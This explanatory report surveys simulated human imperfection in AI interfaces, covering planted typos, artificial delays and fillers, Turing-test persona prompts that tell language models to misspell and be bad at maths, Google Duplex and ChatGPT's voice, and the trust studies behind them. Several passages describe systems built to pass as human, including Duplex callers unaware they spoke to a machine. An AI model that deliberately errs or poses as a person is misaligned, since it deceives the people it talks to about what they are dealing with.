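# Simulated human imperfection in AI interfaces and its effect on user trust

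## What is simulated imperfection, and where did the idea come from?

Designers of chatbots and voice assistants sometimes build in small human failings, such as a misspelled word, a wait before the reply, or an "um". *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) describes a simple chatbot named Angela that interviewed people about their well-being during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants knew only that a "research agent" would be asking the questions. Early in the chat, Angela typed "helo" and then sent "*help", using the asterisk that usually marks a correction in text conversations. In the first interview question, Angela typed "talking" instead of "taking" and again followed it with the right word. Angela made no more mistakes after that. The researchers had written both typos and both corrections into a fixed script.

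Simulated imperfection is a human-like slip, pause or correction that designers add to a system, or train it to produce, even though its task does not require it. Angela's misspellings are an example, because the questions would have worked just as well with every word spelled correctly.

Nearly all examples of simulated imperfection are typos, delays, spoken hesitations or visible self-corrections. Typos are the simplest. Delays lengthen the time between a user's message and the start of the reply, often behind a typing indicator, the moving dots that suggest someone is writing. Spoken hesitations occur in voice systems. Linguists call any break in the flow of speech a disfluency, including silent pauses, repetitions, restarts and fillers such as "um" and "uh". Visible self-corrections show the user a revision as it happens. For example, a word appears, then the cursor backs up and another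 word replaces it.

The kinds overlap. "Helo" followed by "*help" is both a typo and a correction, and is usually called a corrected typo. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024), which presents a chatbot designed to type in full view of the user, sorts the behaviours differently. It classes slow typing and pauses as hesitation, and deleting, inserting and modifying text as self-editing. Either can occur at the level of a character, word, sentence or paragraph. The level matters because fixing one letter suggests a typing slip, while swapping a word for a near-synonym suggests second thoughts about the content. Zhou and Hu wanted repeated changes of wording to express uncertainty, but their system chose what to change at random, so the apparent second thoughts had no connection with any doubt about the answer.

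A false answer is different from a simulated imperfection. When a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle, nobody planned the mistake, and the user may come away believing it. A planted typo doesn't change the quality of the answer. Simulated slowness is also different from real waiting. A language model might compute for forty seconds on a hard problem, while a chatbot simulating slowness has its reply ready in half a second and holds it back for four. The user may see the same moving dots in both cases.

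### Seeming human, being trusted, being relied on

A typo is one of many anthropomorphic cues, features of a system that invite people to treat it as human. Angela's name is another, and Zhou and Hu mention human-like avatars, a conversational tone and emotional wording from earlier research. Such cues can affect even people who know they are using a machine. In a series of experiments in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University found that people apply social rules to computers. In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favorably when they answered on that same computer than on a different one, much as they might be kinder when assessing a person face to face.

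Researchers measure several reactions to these cues. One is perceived humanness, which is how human a system seems to a user, whether or not the user believes it is a person. Bluvstein and colleagues measured it by combining the answers to four questions: how human the agent seemed, how likely it was to be a bot or a human, whether it would get a joke, and whether it ever got tired at work. The second question measures what people believed Angela was, while the first measures their impression of it, so a high combined score can mean either that people were fooled or that they found the program lifelike. Researchers also use questionnaires to measure social presence, the related feeling of being in contact with someone.

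Trust is a user's attitude that a system can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is whether the user follows the system's answer. The two often differ. Someone may rate a chatbot as trustworthy and still check the dose of a medicine elsewhere, or complain about a navigation app and still follow all its directions. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong.

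An experiment in which typos make a chatbot seem human doesn't show that people trust it more, and higher trust ratings don't show that people would follow its bad advice. The early history of simulated imperfection is only about seeming human, because the people who first found a use for it were trying to win a game.

### Turing's wrong sum

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", now called the Turing test. An interrogator puts typed questions to two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, and has to work out which is which.

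In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and replies 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not remark on the error or say whether the witness is the human or the machine. The wrong digit seems unlikely to be his own slip or the printer's, because he observes shortly afterwards that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic", and the specimen answer shows both. It is also a very human mistake, since anyone who adds the columns by hand and forgets to carry the one from the tens to the hundreds gets 105621.

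Turing later makes the tactic explicit when he takes up the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could expose one by setting it arithmetic problems. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get the sums right, but would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He adds that a mechanical fault would probably show itself in a poor choice of mistake, so the machine needs to make the kinds of errors people make rather than give random wrong numbers.

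The same passage distinguishes between errors of functioning, where a fault stops the machine from behaving as designed, and errors of conclusion, where the machine's output is false. A planted mistake in a sum or a deliberate misspelling such as "Helo" is an odd case, because the output is wrong but the machine is working exactly as designed.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes. Some later discussions turned this into a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of language models that imitate particular people, treats the figure as a forecast separate from the test's criterion, which is surely the right reading of Turing's text. Researchers now usually ask whether interrogators do better than chance.

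### Typos at the Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize turned the game into an annual competition. From 1990 to 2020, programmers entered systems that tried to fool a panel of expert judges. The organisers never deemed one to have passed, according to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). Some of the programmers put typos into their programs to make them seem more human. Bluvstein and colleagues take this anecdote from a book by Brian Christian, a writer who once took part in a Turing test competition as a human witness. Bluvstein and colleagues noted that the idea lacked empirical support, and that several studies of emails and essays had instead found that readers thought less of people who misspelled words.

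An imitation contest still creates an incentive to simulate imperfection, because it penalises a machine for being better than a person at anything the judges can check, including spelling, which is one of the first things they see.

### Language models with a persona

More recently, Turing tests have included large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. These models spell almost perfectly and answer within seconds, so anyone who enters one has to hide both traits.

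Jones and Bergen, then at the University of California San Diego, simulated human imperfection through the instructions they gave to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They told the models to be young, blunt and a little silly, to write mostly in lower case, to be bad at maths, and to misspell words as people do when typing fast. They also told them not to overdo the spelling errors, especially at the start of a conversation. The software delayed each message by a time that depended mainly on its length. Each interrogator chatted with one witness for up to five minutes, then judged whether it was human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s used as a baseline, in 22%. They judged the real humans to be human in only 67%.

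When the interrogators explained their verdicts, 43% of the reasons concerned linguistic style. Spelling and grammar errors were among the most common reasons for judging a witness human, while excessive informality and seeming to force a persona were among the most common for judging it a machine. Slow responses were ambiguous too. One interrogator was completely sure that GPT-4 was a human who "took a while ti Google Addis ababa" [sic]. Another was equally sure that a human witness was a machine, and complained of long response times.

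An interrogator who questions one witness at a time can compare the machine only with their own idea of how humans behave. Turing's three-party version is harder for the machine because it adds a real person for comparison. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen ran this version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025). The interrogator saw a split screen with a human in one chat and an AI system in the other, questioned both for up to five minutes, and then had to pick the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as witness, and 1,023 games remained after exclusions.

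Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. The short one contained the rules of the game, some recent news, and an explanation that this was a Turing test in which the goal was to convince the interrogator of being human. The longer one added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human, so guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

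| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the actual person nearly three times in four when it used the persona, but without the persona it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in the study's statistical test. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI system.

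The experiment cannot establish how much mistakes contributed to the models' success, because the persona changed age, temperament, vocabulary and style together, and no condition varied errors alone. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, reports Bergen's explanation that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would. Jones and Bergen's description of the persona mentions slang but not misspelling, which featured prominently in their 2024 prompt. Their evidence is the reasons interrogators gave. Linguistic style was the most frequent type, at 27%, and it included remarks such as "they had a typo".

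Verdicts were among the most accurate when interrogators picked a witness as the human because the witness made a mistake or didn't know something any AI should know. So the models had not fully learned Turing's trick of getting things wrong, and they imitated human style more convincingly than human ignorance.

Jones and Bergen argue that the models could not have passed by "cheap tricks" of grammar and vocabulary alone, because a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. Their own account of the result gives reason to doubt this. They say the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old, and that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. If that idea is partly a stereotype, a machine with a well-chosen surface style can beat a real person who makes no effort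 to fit it.

The central result has held up in longer games. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, against 17% for ELIZA. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports on games in Finnish, where the researchers had expected language and culture to make imitation harder. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, which is close to chance, though the sample is small.

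Speech has been harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation systems, listeners took the best English system for a human 38% of the time and real speakers 87% of the time. The systems tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gap may be smaller now. But a spoken system still has to get timing and intonation right as well as words, and a misplaced "um" may be worse than none.

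All these contests measure whether people mistake a machine for a person. None measured whether the interrogators would trust the witness or act on its advice, and someone can decide that a bad speller is human and still not believe what they write. For an ordinary chatbot or voice assistant, we also need evidence on whether typos, pauses and fillers change how much people trust the system, and whether the system deserves that change. Angela's "*help" was in the script from the start and would have appeared even if everything Angela typed afterwards had been false.

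## How are typos, delays and hesitations built into AI systems?

A fixed script like Angela's works only when the designer knows every line in advance. A chatbot built on a language model writes a new reply each time, so designers can't script its slips. They can prompt the model to make them, as Jones and Bergen did when they told GPT-4 to misspell words and be bad at maths. These slips are part of the answer, and an instruction to be bad at maths can make the answer worse. Designers can instead keep the model's reply as it is and change only how the software displays it.

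### Typing in view of the user

Zhou and Hu changed only how the model's reply is displayed. Their platform, which they released as open-source software, sends the user's question to an OpenAI model and waits for the complete reply. It then prepares a starting text, a list of edits and a final text, and plays them back on screen letter by letter behind a flashing cursor.

Four settings control the rhythm: the time per character, the pause before each word, the speed of deletion and the speed of the cursor. The software draws the times from a normal distribution, in which most values lie near the average and a few far from it. If the average time per character were 150 milliseconds and the standard deviation 50, for example, about two-thirds of the characters would take between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Designers can also add longer breaks and set how often they occur. Zhou and Hu write that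 a longer pause before a word can indicate deeper contemplation, but the length of the pause depends only on the settings and a random draw.

The software makes edits in a similar way. It picks characters, words or sentences at random, at a preset rate, and deletes, inserts or modifies text there. To modify a word, it types a synonym first and then replaces it with the word the model wrote. If the model's reply was "Tennis is a great way to relax", the user might see "Tennis is a good way to relax" and then watch "good" become "great". To simulate a deletion, the software types an extra word from a list of common chat vocabulary and then removes it. It edits each element only once. It can also protect the start of a sentence from some changes because people seldom revise that part.

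A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and a designer could use those probabilities to decide where the display should hesitate. Zhou and Hu's platform doesn't use them, so it is as likely to revise a word the model gave a very high probability as one with likely alternatives.

Zhou and Hu piloted the platform with 20 people and analysed 11, because the others left incomplete data or, in one case, failed an attention check. Each participant chatted about hobbies with three partners, exchanging up to five messages with each. Blue was the baseline and replied quickly, Green typed with hesitation, and Red combined hesitation with self-editing. Participants learned only at the end that all three were AI. The baseline also had a simulated delay, because Zhou and Hu showed participants a waiting screen with a promised connection time of 5 to 15 seconds. They added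 it because a partner who is always available might seem like a bot.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Blue (baseline) | Green (hesitation) | Red (hesitation and self-editing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 2.46 | 1.73 | 2.91 |
| Naturalness | 2.91 | 2.27 | 3.00 |
| Response time | 4.55 | 3.46 | 3.82 |
| Participants who liked it best | 3 | 2 | 6 |

None of the differences in ratings were statistically significant, and even Red's score for human-likeness was below the middle of the scale. Zhou and Hu still count two of their hypotheses as supported: that self-editing makes an agent seem more human, and that it makes an agent seem more competent (Red's competence rating was 3.82 and Blue's was 3.45). But a study of eleven people that found no significant differences can't support either hypothesis.

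They also write in their abstract that the results suggest an improvement in trustworthiness, but participants did not rate trust. They rated response time, competence, satisfaction, friendliness, easiness, clarity, naturalness and human-likeness. The pilot also did not measure reliance, because the chat was about hobbies and gave participants no advice to follow or reject.

Green's poor results are hard to interpret. All three agents used the same language model under the same restrictions, which limited the length of replies and made the model lose track of earlier messages. Participants complained that Green repeated what they had said and could not follow the conversation, problems unrelated to typing speed. In a sample this small, a few bad conversations can pull down an average.

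Some participants liked Red's slowness and thought it seemed to be considering its replies. One noticed that it corrected its typos and found the imitation of human behaviour a little "creepy". Another mistook the planted edits for the model's real working and advised the designers to hide the "intermediate output of the autoregressive model", meaning the drafts of a system that writes one piece of text at a time. A technically informed user can therefore misread this kind of display too, though differently from someone who thinks a person is typing.

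### Calculating a delay

The most obvious way to set a response delay is to match the time a person would need to type the message. At 40 words (about 200 characters) a minute, a 120-character reply would take 36 seconds. Few people will watch a typing indicator that long for two short sentences, so designers assume a faster typing speed or cap the delay.

Companies that sell chatbot-building software offer message delays and typing indicators. One help page, *Typing Indicator And Message Delay*, lists settings for a minimum delay, a maximum delay and a time per word, along with a switch that shows a typing indicator during the wait. The software can multiply the number of words by the time per word and keep the result between the two limits. At 100 milliseconds per word, a reply of about 24 words would appear after 2.4 seconds, which a person could match only by typing 600 words a minute.

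Landbot, another chatbot builder, bases its delay on how fast people read. In its example, a long message would take 12 seconds at 100 words a minute, but a maximum delay cuts this to three. A cap this low removes most of the variation that makes a length-based delay resemble typing, because at 100 words a minute every message longer than five words arrives after the same wait. Raising the words-per-minute setting instead shortens the delays but keeps long messages slower than short ones. Landbot also has a constant setting that ignores length and waits half a second by default.

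Pauses between messages can also give people time to read, in which case they are only partly a simulated imperfection. Typebot, a similar product, emulates typing by default partly so that people can read several message bubbles one after another. Its makers advise against setting the speed too low, because a bot built with their software isn't supposed to pass for a real human.

OpenAI has recently been removing waits from its text chats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, then add findings to the same answer. Text that appears gradually in this way reflects work in progress. The notes also describe an August 2026 fix to the iPhone app. Before the fix, users who returned to a conversation could see a completed answer slowly replay as if ChatGPT were still writing it. OpenAI doesn't suggest that this was intentional,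 but it made finished text look unfinished, as Zhou and Hu's platform did.

### Putting "um" into speech

In speech, a hesitation has to come at a plausible place and sound right. In *Enhancing Naturalness in LLM-Generated Utterances through Disfluency Insertion*, Hassan, Lison and Halvorsen (2024) handled these problems separately: they inserted disfluencies into the text, then had a speech synthesiser read it aloud.

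To learn where disfluencies belong, researchers used Switchboard, a collection of transcribed telephone conversations. They paired each sentence as spoken, including "uh", repeated words and false starts, with a cleaned-up version. Then they trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 language model on about 32,000 of these pairs to turn the clean sentence back into the messy one. Given "I remember your birthday", such a model might produce "I remember your bir- birthday".

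The trained model added too many disfluencies. On 3,610 new sentences, it was disfluent at 86% of the points where the real speakers had been, but only about half of the disfluencies it produced matched theirs. The excess was greatest for fillers and silent pauses, with 12.9 per sample compared with 5.0 in the human speech. Real speakers hesitate for reasons such as searching for a word or changing their minds about how to finish a sentence. The model worked from complete sentences and copied only the places where such hesitations tend to occur.

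Hassan and colleagues compared three speech synthesisers and chose Bark because it handled broken-off words best. All three sometimes produced buzzing or long, disruptive pauses, so the researchers regenerated any clip in which they detected such noise.

They then asked 41 people to listen to ten short conversations, five with added disfluencies and five without. On a five-point scale from scripted to spontaneous, the fluent clips averaged 2.58 and the disfluent ones 2.91. The disfluent clips were rated slightly less intelligible, at 4.23 compared with 4.42. Both differences were statistically significant, but the two sets of clips contained different conversations. The fluent set included lines such as "Every challenge is an opportunity", which would sound scripted in any delivery. Using the same conversations with and without disfluencies would have been a better test. Listeners rated only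 how spontaneous and how clear the conversations sounded, not whether they trusted the speakers.

Hassan and colleagues had in mind the virtual characters that some organisations use to train staff for difficult conversations, such as interviewing children who may have suffered abuse. People under stress speak less fluently, so a character that never hesitated would prepare staff poorly. The task itself therefore calls for disfluency, unlike reading a weather forecast.

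Developers can also have a speech model learn hesitations from recordings instead of writing "um" into the text. Google DeepMind (2024) trained a model to generate two-speaker dialogue, first on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech and then on a much smaller set of high-quality recordings. The smaller set contained unscripted conversations between voice actors, including their "umm"s and "aah"s. The model generates a sequence of small units of sound, which another program turns into audio, so it produces fillers the same way as any other speech.

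Designers have less control over fillers when a model learns them together with rhythm, intonation and other features of speech. Hassan and colleagues could restore fluent speech by leaving out the insertion step, but such a model has no separate step to remove. Its developers can choose different recordings or change its instructions, but the model can produce an "um" without anyone deciding that a particular sentence needs one.

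### Google Duplex

On 8 May 2018 Google announced Duplex, a system that telephoned businesses to make bookings for users. In *Google Duplex*, the Google engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) published recordings of it arranging a haircut and calling a restaurant, and explained why it said "hmm" and "uh".

Duplex produced speech partly by joining ready-made units of sound, and its engineers added disfluencies where neighbouring units differed widely, presumably because a hesitation makes a rough join less noticeable. They also added disfluencies during waits to signal that the system was still processing, as people do when they gather their thoughts. They reported that conversations with disfluencies sounded more familiar and natural in user studies, but gave no figures.

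Duplex's designers also had mixed reasons for how they timed its responses. People expect an instant response to a simple "hello?", so the system used faster, less reliable methods there and could answer in under a tenth of a second. Leviathan and Matias write that they usually coupled the roughest of these shortcuts with more hesitant responses, like those of a person who hasn't fully understood. This hesitation was an informative cue, one that varies with something real in the system, because it accompanied a less thorough analysis of what the other person had said. In other cases the engineers made the system slower than it needed to be, because they found that extra delay after a really complex sentence could make the conversation feel more natural.

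A receptionist who heard Duplex say "uh" couldn't tell whether it was still processing, had taken a shortcut, or was joining two pieces of audio that didn't fit together well. The receptionist also hadn't chosen to deal with an AI system. The user who wanted the haircut asked the Google Assistant for an appointment and never heard the call, so the human-like touches were for the receptionist's benefit.

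On the day it announced Duplex, Google played recordings of the system at its developer conference, and the businesses' staff did not appear to realise that they were talking to a machine. There was a quick backlash. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration horrifying and objected in particular to the use of "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person on the other end. Leviathan and Matias had written that transparency was a key part of the service and that Google would experiment with the right approach over the following months. Within days, Google made a firmer promise to build disclosure into the feature and make sure that the system was appropriately identified, but it did not promise to remove the fillers.

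### ChatGPT's new voice

Eight years later, hesitant machine speech reached a much larger audience. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began replacing the voice in ChatGPT with a new family of models called GPT-Live. More than 150 million people a week were already talking to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Atty Eleti, the product lead for ChatGPT Voice, predicts in Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) that voice could become "kind of the primary interface to computing".

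Earlier versions of ChatGPT's voice took turns with the user. The software waited for silence before replying, so it could mistake a short pause for the end of a sentence and interrupt. GPT-Live is full-duplex, so it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, it selects an action such as talking, listening, waiting or breaking in. *One model talks another one thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes backchannels among these actions. Backchannels are the small noises, such as "hmm" and "yeah", that listeners make to show they are paying attention.

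OpenAI writes that the model says "mhmm" or "got it" so that users know it is following along. This explanation does not mention "um", which is a sign of hesitation rather than listening. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a document about the models' training and safety, describes the training data only in general terms and does not discuss fillers. The hesitations could come from recordings of real conversations, as in Google DeepMind's model, from a deliberate choice of style, or from both.

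In TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice*, the journalist Becca Caddy describes an update that added "umms", "hmms", drawn-out "yeeeahs", sighs and pauses in the middle of a thought. Caddy doesn't name the model, but the description fits GPT-Live. At first she thought the voice was broken. Across several voices, she counted more than 100 filler words and conversational noises in about 20 minutes, or roughly one every 12 seconds. Maple produced 20 "hmmms" in a conversation of about five minutes, while Arbor made fewer noises but paused in odd places.

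The count is one irritated person's tally, and it mixes hesitations with signs of agreement such as "yeah, totally". The change in Caddy's behaviour during the experiment is more revealing. She disliked the voices throughout and never thought a person was there, yet she found herself talking more naturally, and eventually more openly, about her priorities and the week ahead. She did not report trusting ChatGPT's answers any more than before.

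Some of GPT-Live's talk covers a real wait. When a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, the voice model passes it to a more capable text model and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that this works only briefly, because the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". The two OpenAI engineers therefore put much of their effort into shortening the wait, for example by having the system prepare the text model at the start of a call, before the user has asked anything difficult. Unlike the Duplex engineers, they do not describe adding any delay to make the conversation feel natural.

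In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1, an update with a wider range of short phrases to signal that it is searching. Users can learn something about the system from a phrase that appears only during a search, but not from a "hmmm" before an answer that is ready, though both may sound like a person stopping to think.

In matched conversations of five to ten minutes, OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with the previous version on conversational flow, interruptions and naturalness. They strongly preferred GPT-Live, but OpenAI tested the new voice as a whole and made no comparison that removed only the fillers. OpenAI also tested for emotional reliance, which means unhealthy attachment to an AI system and is different from following its answers. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the larger GPT-Live model scored 0.82 for handling this safely and its predecessor scored 0.88, a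 difference that was not statistically significant.

Since September 2026, other companies have been able to put the same voice into their own products and set its tone, pace and conversational style through written instructions (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The voice costs five cents a minute, and OpenAI suggests using it for telephone calls, from restaurant reservations to customer support. Yelp already uses it to answer businesses' phones. Its chief technology officer, Alex Levy, reports that callers have started to speak in "fuller, more natural sentences", much as Caddy did.

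## Do typos make a chatbot seem more human?

Typos are probably the easiest simulated imperfection to study, because a researcher can misspell one word and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. Still, the results are mixed. Typos made a chatbot seem less human in some experiments and more human in others. The clearest difference between the two groups of experiments is whether the chatbot corrected its mistakes, but that can't explain all of the conflicting results.

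### Typos that stay uncorrected

David Westerman, Aaron Cross and Peter Lindmark published one of the earlier experiments in 2018. Participants typed prepared questions to a "chatbot" that a researcher was operating. Those who received replies with typos found the respondent less human than those who received replies without them. They also thought it less intelligent and less socially attractive, as Bluvstein and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

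Westerman and colleagues chose their typos partly at random, whereas people's typing errors follow patterns, such as hitting a neighbouring key, swapping two letters or leaving one out. In *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021) took such patterns from a 1964 classification of typing errors and built them into a German-language chatbot that handled e-bike bookings. They expected these more realistic typos to make the chatbot seem more human.

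Each of the 228 participants, who were 24 years old on average, made a mock booking with one of four chatbots. Two gave bare instructions such as "Enter the date:". The other two introduced themselves as Laura, used emoticons, showed blinking dots and waited longer before longer replies. One chatbot of each kind made typos, such as "Heloo" for "Hello" and "dat" for "date", and never corrected them.

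| Average score | Bare chatbot | Bare chatbot with typos | Laura | Laura with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 4.33 | 3.85 | 6.50 | 5.76 |
| Social presence | 1.63 | 1.80 | 3.76 | 3.13 |
| Service quality | 4.25 | 4.04 | 5.41 | 5.02 |

Typos lowered the perceived humanness of Laura, the chatbot with a name, emoticons and other human touches, by 0.74 points, about a third of what those touches had added. The drop was smaller for the chatbot without them, and not statistically significant. Service quality also fell for both chatbots, but neither fall was statistically significant.

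Laura's social presence also fell, but the evidence for this is weaker. Scores varied much more in some groups than in others, so Bührke and colleagues lowered their significance threshold from 5% to 1%. The result suggesting that typos affected Laura differently from the bare chatbot would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time, which narrowly misses the stricter threshold, but they still report it as significant.

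The participants' comments help to explain why the typos backfired. They told the developers, rather than Laura, to improve the chatbot's language skills, and called typing errors "a sign of unprofessionalism". One wrote that the chatbot was "not ready for society until the developer corrects the mistakes". Laura had told them at the start that it was not a human being, so they had reason to attribute the typos to a programmer who hadn't proofread the script rather than to someone mistyping.

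Bührke and colleagues suggested future research on chatbots that react to their own errors, for instance by apologising. Angela, the interviewer that typed "helo" and then corrected it to "*help", does something similar.

### Typos that the chatbot corrects

Bluvstein and colleagues ran five main experiments, two supplementary ones and a pilot, with 3,399 participants in total. The main experiments all compared an agent that made and corrected typos with one that made none. The table gives average perceived humanness on a scale from 1 to 7.

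| Study | What participants did | No typo | Corrected typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Chatted with a scripted chatbot | 3.27 | 3.99 |
| 1B | Chatted with a human research assistant | 3.58 | 4.31 |
| 1C | Looked at a screenshot of an agent's greeting | 2.73 | 5.15 |
| 2 | Chatted with a scripted chatbot | 3.45 | 4.07 |
| 3, identity unclear | Watched a greeting appear line by line | 3.14 | 4.97 |
| 3, declared chatbot | Watched the same greeting | 2.53 | 3.25 |
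| 3, declared human | Watched the same greeting | 3.78 | 5.30 |

In Study 1A, Angela interviewed participants about well-being. Both versions of Angela paused as if reading the participant's last message, then showed a typing indicator while "typing" at about seven characters a second. The 0.72-point increase therefore came from adding two corrected typos to a chatbot that already had simulated delays and a typing indicator.

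In Study 1B, the agents were human research assistants, who chatted with 200 participants and either made and corrected two typos or made none. Those who made none scored only 3.58, below the middle of the scale and below Angela's 3.99 with typos. The comparison with Angela is rough because the two studies had different participants, but it shows that a short, polite text chat does little to establish that someone is a person.

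Study 1C produced by far the largest difference, though in a much more artificial setting. Participants imagined having a problem with their mobile phone company and looked at a screenshot of a customer service agent's greeting. In one version, the agent misspelled "else" as "esle" and corrected it in the next message. A supplementary study with 815 participants compared how a corrected typo, the agent's name, its gender and a photograph of a person affected perceived humanness. The typo had the strongest effect.

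Study 2 used live chat again and added a third version of the chatbot, which made the same two typos without correcting them. This comparison matters most for the conflict with earlier research. The version with uncorrected typos scored 3.50, almost the same as the version without typos (3.45) and clearly below the version that corrected its typos (4.07). Bluvstein and colleagues found the same pattern in a second supplementary study, with different typos and a button-operated chatbot.

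These live results apply only to conversations in which nothing had revealed that Angela was a chatbot. The program could not handle questions, so any message with a question mark triggered a stock reply asking the participant to answer as best they could. In Study 2, Bluvstein and colleagues excluded 51 of the 603 people they had recruited because something they typed had exposed the chatbot in this way. They had planned these exclusions in advance. A corrected typo might not win over someone who has just seen Angela misunderstand a simple question.

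Study 3 tested whether the effect depends on uncertainty about who is typing. All 386 participants watched a greeting from a phone company's agent. Bluvstein and colleagues told some of them that Angela was a new AI-powered chatbot, told others that she was a new employee, and left the rest to guess. A corrected typo added 1.83 points when Angela's identity was unclear and 0.72 when participants knew that Angela was a chatbot. All 127 people in the chatbot group correctly reported afterwards what Angela was, so the typo made a machine seem more human to people who had not mistaken it for a person. (Whether telling them is enough to avoid deceiving them is a separate matter.)

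The typo raised the declared chatbot's score modestly, to 3.25. That was still below the middle of the scale and about level with the unidentified agent that made no typo.

Corrections therefore explain why typos helped in these experiments and not in Bührke and colleagues', but not why uncorrected typos hurt Laura and made no difference to Angela. The way the researchers measured humanness may partly explain that difference. Bührke and colleagues based their score on whether the chatbot seemed human-like, competent, conscientious and committed to the user's questions. Anyone who thinks typos are careless will rate the chatbot as less competent and conscientious, which lowers its "humanness" score even if it seems just as much like a person. A chatbot that seems sloppy could still score well on Bluvstein and colleagues' four questions, such as whether it would get a joke.

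The tasks differed too. Laura kept making mistakes while taking a bike booking, including in the names of the pickup cities. Angela made two mistakes early in an interview where its spelling had no practical consequences.

### What a correction suggests

Bluvstein and colleagues argue that correcting a typo, rather than making one, is evidence of a mind. To correct a typo, a writer has to monitor the conversation closely enough to notice it and care about making a poor impression. People tend to think that machines do neither.

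Their experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly, and other explanations could account for the same results. The researchers list questions about the agent's warmth, competence and helpfulness, among other things, but none about whether it was checking its own messages or cared what people thought of it.

A correction draws attention to the typo, but that doesn't seem to explain why corrected typos make an agent seem more human than uncorrected ones. In Study 2, 66 of the 173 people who saw uncorrected typos failed a question about which typo the agent had made, compared with 23 of the 156 who saw corrected ones. When Bluvstein and colleagues excluded everyone who had failed the question, the results stayed the same. So people who noticed the uncorrected typos were apparently no more inclined to think the agent human.

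Another possible explanation is that typos suggest a body, since a person types "helo" for "help" when a finger lands one key to the left. Bluvstein and colleagues raise this possibility, and one of their four questions, about whether the agent ever gets tired, concerns the body fairly directly. But the results also hold for the plain question of how human the agent seemed. The second supplementary study is further evidence against this explanation. Its typos were "meat" for "meet" and "plajiarisim" for "plagiarism", and the second looks much more like a spelling mistake than a slip of the finger. Correcting these typos still made the agent seem more human. Bluvstein and colleagues did not compare slips of the finger with spelling mistakes within one experiment, so slips may still have a stronger effect.

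Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. This is most likely in Studies 1C and 3, where they saw little except a greeting with a conspicuous mistake and then rated how human the agent was. The effects there were as large as 2.42 points, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 in the live chats, where a cover story about well-being or shopping gave people something else to think about. The gap could also arise because people who have seen only a greeting have little else to judge by. And the pilot suggests that participants who tried to guess might have guessed wrong. Only 18% of its 403 participants could think of a situation where typos might help, and the group on average expected customers to be less interested in dealing with an agent who made and corrected them. The live chats are still the better guide to how much more human a corrected typo makes an agent seem.

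The comments about Laura's developers suggest another explanation, which fits both sets of experiments. When people see a typo, they may wonder who made it. If a chatbot writes "Heloo" and carries on, the obvious person to blame is whoever wrote its script. But a programmer who noticed the typo would fix it in the script rather than add a second message with the right spelling. A correction therefore seems to come from someone typing live. That inference is reasonable, but it was wrong in the chatbot studies, because the correction was scripted too.

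An experiment could separate this explanation from the one about self-monitoring by having a chatbot correct its typos with a visible label such as "spelling corrected automatically". The system would still be monitoring its own messages, but users would not imagine a person typing. If the chatbot then seemed no more human than a version without typos, the impression of a live typist would explain most of the effect of correcting typos.

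### Liking, helpfulness and trust

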